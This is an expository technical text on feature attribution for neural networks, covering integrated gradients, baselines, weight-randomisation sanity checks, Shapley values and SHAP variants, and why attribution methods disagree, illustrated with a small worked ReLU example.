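Ancona and colleagues prove in general that, for the methods they study, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature is not enough to describe how features interact. This is a problem for realism about attributions in particular. The effect of removing any given group is a definite fact about the network, but the network may not contain "contributions" in the sense of amounts that each belong to one input and can be added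 together.

In an experiment on a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by how much the output drops when that pixel alone is set to zero. They then removed pixels in order of score. Removing them in occlusion's order changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, integrated gradients' order had the larger effect. The researchers conclude that occlusion is better at finding pixels that matter individually, and integrated gradients at finding pixels that matter together. Users can't judge which heatmap is more accurate until they know which kind of importance they need.

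The methods also agree in fewer cases than the proof may suggest. Plain gradients give different scores, (2, 0) instead of (4, 0), and can even rank inputs differently, as the investments showed. The agreement also does not extend to networks that replace the ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful results for it. And people who use LRP often choose other rules or combine several, as the researchers studying tissue images did. If a rule passes relevance only to inputs that push a unit's total up, the second unit's 1 goes entirely to x1 and the scores at (2, 1) become (3, 1). They still add up to 4, but x2 now seems to have helped.

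### The axioms for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. The method satisfies six of them.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
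| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores |

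Plain gradients fail sensitivity on the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Integrated gradients average the slope along the line from x = 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in input gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in output.

The first five axioms do not determine which path to take. Suppose the input to the running network moves from (0, 2) to (2, 1). If x1 changes first, the output goes from 2 to 4 and stays there when x2 changes, so the scores are (2, 0). If x2 changes first, the output drops to 1 and then rises to 4, so the scores are (3, −1). The straight line gave (8/3, −2/3), and all three pairs add up to 2. Averaging the scores over every order in which the features could change leads to Shapley values, which the next section covers.

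Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that symmetry is not enough to single out the straight line among paths on which no feature reverses direction. They single it out by adding a requirement called affine scale invariance, under which changing a feature's unit and zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, should not change the scores as long as the baseline is converted too. This is a sensible demand on a measurement. But it does not show that the straight line reflects how the network computes, since the network processes the input once, without moving to it from the baseline.

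The formula can also fail to give an answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that the gradient of max(x1, x2) doesn't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a crease where x1 equals x2. The example network has the same crease. Software still returns scores at (1, 1), because a programmer chose the slope to use for a ReLU at exactly zero. A slope of 0 gives (1, 1) and a slope of 1 gives (2, 0). That choice, rather than the network, determines the scores here, though inputs exactly on such a crease are presumably rare in practice.

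Despite these gaps, the scores can still help us learn about a network. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell some atoms apart. This inspection confirmed the fault the scores had suggested, without relying on any axiom.

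### Choosing a baseline

The baseline has a larger effect on the running network than the choice between LRP and integrated gradients. These are the integrated gradients for (2, 1) from five baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Scores for (2, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| (−2, 2) | 0 | (4.8, −0.8) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | (8/3, −2/3) | 2 |
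| (2, 3) | 5 | (0, −1) | −1 |

With (2, 3) as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes none of the difference in output to x1 and all of it to x2. This correctly explains why the output is 4 rather than 5, but it does not help explain why the output is 4 rather than 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero. Both (0, 0) and (−2, 2) pass this check on the running network but give different scores, so the check is not enough to choose a baseline. They also say that the baseline should contain no signal. Someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, but with that picture as the baseline, the heatmap for an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

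"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests an all-black image as the baseline for pictures. It concedes that random noise also contains no objects, but says black may give cleaner images of edges. This reason supports plausibility, since it concerns how the heatmap looks. For text, the paper recommends a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. That reason concerns how the network was trained, so it better supports a claim of faithfulness.

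The main objection to a black baseline follows from the formula. A feature whose value equals the baseline doesn't change between the baseline and the input, so it scores zero however the network uses it. If a network recognises crows partly by their black feathers, a black baseline gives those feathers no credit. Schlegel and Hänsch, in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), trace this objection to Sturmfels and colleagues (2020), who argued that a baseline should represent missing information and that black often doesn't. Schlegel and Hänsch work with radar images of floods, where pixel values have a physical meaning and even a standard grey patch can distort the results.

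What a zero input represents depends on how the data is encoded. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images of digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which makes the zero input a uniform grey. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would have been a blank background. Gradient times input and LRP have no explicit baseline setting, but Ancona and colleagues note that one can read them as using zero implicitly, so the encoding affects them too.

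There may be no perfect substitute for a missing feature. Ancona and colleagues observe that a baseline has to be a possible value of the input, so a network can't distinguish a missing pixel from one that is actually black. Averaging over plausible replacements avoids a single arbitrary value, but they describe this as extremely slow and only marginally better. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, random training examples and a blurred copy of the picture.

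These alternative baselines are easier to defend when each is matched to a question. A doctor may want to know why a patient's risk score is higher than the average patient's, or why it is higher than last year, and each question implies a different baseline. According to Schlegel and Hänsch, Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) used several baselines to answer different scientific questions about the same climate network. If a user has no contrast in mind, the honest course is to show the scores from several reasonable baselines. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

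### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether popular heatmaps depended on the trained network. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so it has learned nothing about how pictures relate to labels. They ran the tests on networks for photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

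Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed. It works like plain gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Its heatmaps hardly changed as the researchers randomized the network's weights, and the heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without a trained network.

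For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure of similarity. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input or its distance from the baseline, so the image's outline remains visible whatever the weights are, and a pixel with the value zero scores zero in any network. Anyone who judges these heatmaps only by whether they trace the object is therefore partly judging the input image.

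Yona and Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the results might reflect the tasks more than the methods. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. If even an untrained network responds mainly to the digit, the heatmaps before and after training should look alike, through no fault of the method. They therefore designed tasks where the correct heatmap was known and an untrained network would be unlikely to produce it. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one.

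Their examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. On the original tasks, however, someone using it to debug an image classifier could still fail to notice that the weights were random. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests but conclude that passing them may be too weak a condition to tell methods apart. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, but noted that this depended on how the weights were randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that starts randomising at the output layer.

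The tests have nevertheless become routine. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists weight randomisation among its measures of fidelity and extends it to any type of explanation whose similarity can be measured. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still count failed sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cumulative test to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a method that returned the gradient with every sign reversed would react to random weights as strongly as the gradient does, even though all its scores would have the wrong sign.

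The tests presuppose that an explanation must depend on the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues tie this requirement to particular purposes, such as debugging, and allow that a heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights might still reveal something about the architecture. The requirement is hard to reject when the question is why this trained network gave this output. Someone who judged explanations only by how sensible they looked could reject it, but would have to accept an edge detector's output as an explanation of any network that gave the right answer.

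Even so, dependence on the weights is only a proxy for dependence on what is being explained. Doubling both weights into the first unit of the running network and halving the weight from that unit to the output leaves every output the same. An explanation of the network's outputs should therefore stay the same, but an explanation of its internal workings should change, because the first unit's value at (2, 1) is now 6.

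## Shapley values and the claim to a unique answer

Since the scores for the example network depend on which input changes first, an obvious remedy is to average them over every order. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, introduced this rule in 1953 to divide a total among people who produced it together, and it now underlies the widely used SHAP methods. The main argument for the rule is a theorem that no other rule satisfies a certain short list of axioms, but the theorem doesn't prove that Shapley scores are the correct explanation of an output.

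### Sharing a taxi

Ann and Ben share a taxi. Ben's trip alone would cost 1 and Ann's would cost 4. The shared trip also costs 4, because Ben's home is on the way to Ann's. If Ann gets in first, she adds 4 to the bill and Ben adds nothing. If Ben gets in first, he adds 1 and Ann adds 3. Each pays the average of what they add in the two orders, which is 3.5 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. They therefore split the cost of the shared stretch equally, and Ann pays for the rest.

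For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

scoreᵢ = sum over groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the cost or payoff of the group S, and |S| is the number of players in it. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the amount i adds by joining them.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists the four standard axioms that single out this rule, for games in which the empty group is worth zero:

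- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: as with integrated gradients, a weighted sum of games gets the same weighted sum of scores.

Linearity is the least obvious of these. Without it, a rule could give null players zero and divide the total equally among everyone else, so that Ann and Ben would pay 2 each. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes such a rule and quotes two game theorists who consider the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a good reason to want linearity for a common kind of model, one that averages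 the predictions of many decision trees. We would expect such a model's scores to be the average of its trees' scores.

### Input features as players

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". The players are the input features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so someone has to decide what "absent" means. The simplest choice is to set absent features to a baseline. With a baseline of zero, the running network gives these values at (2, 1):

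| Features present | Input to the network | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (2, 0) | 4 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | (2, 1) | 4 |

These are the taxi fares again, so the scores are (3.5, 0.5).

Integrated gradients from the same baseline gave (4, 0), because x2 makes no difference along the straight line to the input. The Shapley calculation also uses the input (0, 1), where x2 raises the output by itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each input moves to its final value in several small steps, and we average over all orders of the steps, the scores approach those of integrated gradients as the steps shrink. With two steps per input, x2's score in the example network falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

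Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem for each method, using sets of axioms that differ in one respect. Shapley values with a baseline satisfy demand monotonicity, meaning that if the output never falls when a feature rises, a higher value of that feature can't lower its score. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality, meaning that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients give 180 and 36, and Shapley values give 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216. Each comes from the only method that satisfies its set of axioms, so we can't use uniqueness to decide which pair is correct.

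### What the theorem takes for granted

Lundberg and Lee replace the classical axioms with three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores and a base value to add up to the output. Missingness gives absent features a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features. They claim that only Shapley values have all three properties "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning once someone has decided how to represent absent features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes the claim sound stronger, calling Shapley values "the only possible method in the broad class of additive feature attribution methods" with these properties, though it then specifies which definition of absence SHAP uses.

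The original theorem also had a gap. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding the features in one fixed order satisfies all three properties. In the running network, starting with x1 gives (4, 0) and starting with x2 gives (3, 1). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) closes the gap by adding a symmetry property, but its proof still assumes a fixed way of representing absent features.

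To conclude that the unique answer is also the correct one, we must also assume that v describes what we want to explain and that an explanation should obey rules for fair division. Fairness matters to Ann and Ben because each could object to being overcharged. Pixels can't be treated unfairly, so the axioms need some other justification when the players are pixels.

### Two ways to leave out a feature

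Instead of a single baseline, most versions of SHAP fill in absent features from data. The interventional method, also called marginal, keeps the present features at their actual values and draws the absent ones from the data without regard to the present ones. The conditional method, also called observational, draws the absent features only from cases that match the present ones:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over all the data

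conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over the data with X_S = x_S

A standard example shows the difference. Suppose f = x1, so the model ignores x2. In the data x2 always equals x1, and both are +1 or −1 with equal chance. At (1, 1), the calculations are:

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

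Only the row for x2 differs. Learning that x2 is 1 lets us infer that x1 is also 1, but setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 free to take either value.

So the conditional method gives half the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axioms apply to v, not f, and x2 is not a null player in the conditional game. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example, with features coded 0 and 1, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They think people care about whether f itself depends on the feature.

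### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional method but approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right choice and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional version make SHAP worse. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Income and postcode may be linked in the world, but anyone can change the postcode on the form without changing the income. The entered numbers cause the output, so an analyst can calculate the effect of changing them without knowing how the real features affect one another.

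They support this argument with experiments on linear models, where they define a feature's true contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional scores came much closer to this target than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the target is the interventional Shapley value, so conditional scores could not have come closer. The experiments show how much the two methods can differ, but the case for choosing one over the other rests on the causal argument.

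Sundararajan and Najmi found a practical problem with conditional scores. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit. After averaging over all orders, every feature has the same score. Treating patients with similar measurements as matches avoids this, but then the scores depend on how similar the measurements have to be.

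Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Under the conditional method, a feature's score depends on which other features are listed. In the example, x1 scores 1 if it is the only feature on the list, 0.5 if x2 is also listed, and 1/3 if another copy is added. Two auditors could therefore get different scores for the same model because only one of them listed a redundant feature.

The interventional method avoids that problem but runs the model on impossible inputs, such as (1, −1) in the example. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones used by a version of SHAP, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

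Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including SHAP's inventors Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of method can depend on the purpose. They recommend interventional scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the world from the data, and they illustrate each use with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This is expected, since changing a feature that the model doesn't use can't change its prediction. The result also doesn't make the scores good advice about what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed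 with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so at x = 1 the feature gets a score of 2, but any change to x would lower the output.

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than interventional scores did with a sparse model, which tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group. But interventional scores did about as well with a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours. Analysts who want to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the definition of an absent feature.

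The division of labour still seems right. The models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 always give the same output on the data. At (1, 1), their interventional scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), while their conditional scores are all (0.5, 0.5). A method must be able to distinguish such models to check whether a lender's model reads the applicant's postcode, but not to check whether the postcode carries information about the model's decisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for an excluded sensitive feature, though they note that simpler correlation checks can do this too.

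*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes letting an intervention on one feature affect the others as it would in the world. If x2 causes x1 in the example, setting x2 to 1 also sets x1 to 1, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, the scores are (1, 0), even though the model and the data are the same.

Researchers haven't settled on one definition since. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal version aside. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both and calls the choice "a source of controversy". In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey say the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. They also say the two versions give different scores whenever features are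 dependent, which is slightly too strong, since both give the same scores for (x1 + x2)/2.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) splits the data into regions where dependence between features matters less, to reduce the disagreement. This can change what the scores explain. If we split the example into cases where both features are +1 and cases where both are −1, the model's output is constant within each region. Both methods then give (0, 0) at (1, 1), because the output there no longer differs from the average within that region.

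### What a Shapley score is a fact about

With a fixed baseline, the values v(S) are facts about the network. Anyone can, for example, enter (0, 1) into the network and confirm that it outputs 1.

When the values of absent features are drawn from data, the scores depend on both the network and the data, even in the interventional version that is "true to the model". If x1 were +1 in 90% of the cases in the example, its average would be 0.8 and its score at (1, 1) would be 0.2 instead of 1. Sundararajan and Najmi object that two features can then get different scores even though they have the same value and play the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues reply that the feature further from its average accounts for more of the output's distance from its own average, which is fair if the user wants to explain that distance.

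*QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that interventional scores are the average of the scores obtained by using each data point as a baseline. For the running network at (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives (3.5, 0.5) and the baseline (2, 3) gives (0, −1). Averaging them gives (1.75, −0.25), which explains why the output is 4 rather than 2.5, the average of the two baselines' outputs. Neither baseline has an output of 2.5, and the small negative score for x2 doesn't show that x2 raised the output relative to (0, 0) and lowered it relative to (2, 3).

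Conditional scores require more information about the data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defines them through the joint distribution of all the features, which researchers usually have to estimate. In the example, if x2 matched x1 in only 90% of cases, the conditional scores would change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). An error in the estimated distribution would therefore produce wrong scores even if the analyst knew everything about the network.

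The scores also depend on how the analyst expresses the output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between a probability, its log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision can change the sign of a feature's score and which feature ranks as most important. This is a choice of what to explain, and it is harmless if the analyst reports it.

Averaging over orders is a convention for sharing credit and, like the straight line in integrated gradients, corresponds to nothing the network does. This is clearest when features work only in combination. Suppose the model is x1 · x2 and the two features are independent with averages of zero. At (10, 0.1), the output is 1, and each feature gets 0.5. An equal split is reasonable because averaging over either feature makes the output zero, but the model doesn't compute a separate 0.5 from each feature.

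*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can give nonzero scores to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero to relevant ones. A mild version of this occurs in the running network. If both inputs stay between 0 and 2, x1 = 2 guarantees an output of 4 whatever x2 is. In that sense x2 is irrelevant at (2, 1), but it scores 0.5 because it would have raised the output if x1 had been zero. Although the score is a correct average over orders, it is a misleading measure of whether x2 was needed.

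The network need not contain the amounts 3.5 and 0.5, just as it need not contain the (4, 0) from integrated gradients. The function 1.75·x1 + 0.5·x2 has the same output and the same Shapley scores at (2, 1) with a zero baseline. But setting x1 to zero lowers its output by 3.5, compared with 3 for the network. Reporting the values v(S) along with the scores would reveal the difference, but the number of these values grows from four with two features to more than a million with 20.

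## When methods disagree about the same output

Few people could read through a million group values, so people often check a set of scores by running a second method and comparing the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

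### The study that named the problem

Almost all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare raw scores, because the methods produce different kinds of numbers. They considered two methods to disagree when the top features differed, or when those features had a different order or sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. One is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features. One of these, rank correlation, ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order.

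They then compared six methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that usually samples groups of features. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words at the same rank.

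Some of this disagreement follows from the formulas. On the defendants, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. As in the example of the two investments, these can rank features in opposite orders without either being wrong.

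On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 over large regions of the image, while that between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail affects disagreement. It may, but the two pairs differ in their methods as well as in their level of detail.

In a separate online study, they showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, their most common reasons for choosing an explanation were that its method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%) and that the explanation fitted their intuition better (32%). Participants who gave the second reason were using plausibility to judge faithfulness. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven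 of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Disagreements that are not conflicts

One interviewee saw a clear disagreement between two explanations of a loan denial, because the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. Both explanations could be correct if they compared the applicant with different baselines. The model may rate someone who has been bankrupt once as riskier than someone who never has, but safer than someone who has been bankrupt twice.

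Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods differ, it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct. They trace the differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the reference is, which path leads from the reference to the input, which nearby inputs count as local, and what quantity a method passes back through the layers. Not every choice applies to every method.

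Their list is a good test of whether two methods really conflict. An analyst first checks that both methods are explaining the same number from the same network, since a probability and its log-odds can give different rankings, and then compares the five choices. If all five match and the scores still differ, at least one calculation is wrong or too imprecise. If the choices differ, the analyst can restate each result as a claim about the network and ask whether both claims can be true. For example, the integrated gradients from (0, 0) and (2, 3) rank the running network's inputs in opposite orders, but they are answers to different questions about the output. Both claims are true, so their different rankings are not evidence against realism about explanations.

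Sarpong and Commey treat choosing between methods as choosing which axioms to keep, but the user's question can also rule out a method, whatever axioms it satisfies. Their approach also doesn't help someone who made the choices unknowingly. Schlegel and Hänsch covered patches of radar images of floods, varying only the size, shape and fill of the patches, and got heatmaps that sometimes contradicted each other. Anyone who kept the default settings would have seen only one of these heatmaps, with no indication that other settings produced different ones.

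GRANITE, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, is designed to divide the data into regions where such choices stop mattering. It handles interactions between features as well as dependence between them. In their example, the model contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is +1 or −1 equally often and x1 averages zero. One kind of score measures the effect of x1 with everything else averaged out, and it is zero because the two signs of x2 cancel. Another measures what x1 adds once all the other features are known, and it is 3·x1·x2. Within the region where x2 is +1, both scores are 3·x1.

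The program finds regions the way a decision tree does, by splitting on one feature at a time and keeping the splits that most reduce disagreement. For a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, 26% of the disagreement due to interactions remained after one level of splits, and 3% remained after three. The regions were easy to understand, because rentals follow a different daily pattern on working days.

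Herbinger and colleagues say that the method suits effects that change abruptly and may need many regions when they don't. The running network poses another difficulty because its behaviour changes along the diagonal x1 = x2. In the box where x1 is at least 1.5 and x2 is at most 1.5, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for any baseline inside the box. But splits on single features produce only boxes, so following the diagonal would take a staircase of ever smaller boxes. Agreement inside a box also doesn't show which method was right outside it.

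### The impossibility theorem

Once a user has asked a definite question, such as how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to a certain amount while the others stayed fixed, a method can give the wrong answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for questions like this, SHAP and integrated gradients may do no better than guessing.

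The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete methods have scores that add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
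- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A network with a single input is enough to show why the theorem holds. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

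| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of raising x slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| x + 5·ReLU(1 − x) | 5 | 2 | −3 | Output rises |

The first three networks have the same score but respond differently to a change in x. The first and last are identical for all inputs above 1, but their scores have opposite signs. We can give the function any score without changing its behavior near the input, by bending it somewhere else. Because of linearity, the argument extends to models with many features: a model that uses only one of them must get the same score for that feature as the one-input network does.

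In the theorem's formal version, a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. The user has a lowest chance of being right across all models that rise, and another across all models that fall. These two chances can't add up to more than 1, which is the total the user would get by tossing a coin.

Later papers misdescribe the theorem. Sarpong and Commey take it to show that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement unavoidable. But SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, and the theorem is about what can't be learned from their scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) treats the theorem as assuming complex functions, in contrast to its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. But the functions in the table are not complex.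 *Sum-of-Parts* also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones.

The theorem is consistent with the scores being correct. All four in the table give the correct difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0. The mistake is to infer the effect of a change from the score, and people do make it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

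The theorem concerns the worst case, which training may never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They then used the scores to predict what happened when they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on the images.

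Most methods still describe linear models correctly, and the plain gradient reliably detects the effect of sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the network on the changed inputs. At (2, 1), integrated gradients from zero give x2 a score of 0, but running the network on (2, 3) shows that raising x2 by 2 changes the output from 4 to 5. Testing many features together takes many more runs. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of catching a network that is sensitive to them requires about 20,000 runs, and even that assumes a limit on how fast the output can change.

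### Different models with the same decision

The comparisons above vary the method and keep the network fixed. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) instead uses SHAP throughout and varies the model. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model, a logistic regression, on 24 datasets. It then compared their SHAP scores wherever all five models made the same decision. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. For defendants whom one tree-based model and the logistic regression both rated as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

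Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features. In a linear model, a feature's score doesn't depend on the values of the other features. In a tree-based model, one feature's effect can depend on another feature, and the scores then reflect that dependence.

The cause is less certain than the paper suggests. The "same prediction" means only the same label, so one model may put the risk at 51% and the other at 99%. Their scores then have different totals to account for. Scores were also computed exactly for the tree-based models but estimated by sampling for the logistic regression. With LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. To rule out chance effects of training, the study retrained one tree-based model, XGBoost, with different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000 with no spread. But XGBoost at its default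 settings makes little or no use of the seed, so the retrained models were probably copies of each other.

Neural networks fit this account less well. Pairs of networks had an average correlation of only 0.55, barely above the 0.51 between a network and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the randomness of training and accepts it as a limitation of the account.

Whether different scores conflict depends on what is being explained. The function x1 + 2·x2 outputs 4 at (2, 1), as does the network in the running example. From a zero baseline, the function's Shapley scores are (2, 2) and the network's are (3.5, 0.5). These scores don't contradict each other, because they explain two different functions. Similarly, age may be the main factor in one model's decision about a defendant and prior convictions in another's. These explanations conflict only if someone offers the scores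 as the reason why the defendant is dangerous, which is a claim about the world.

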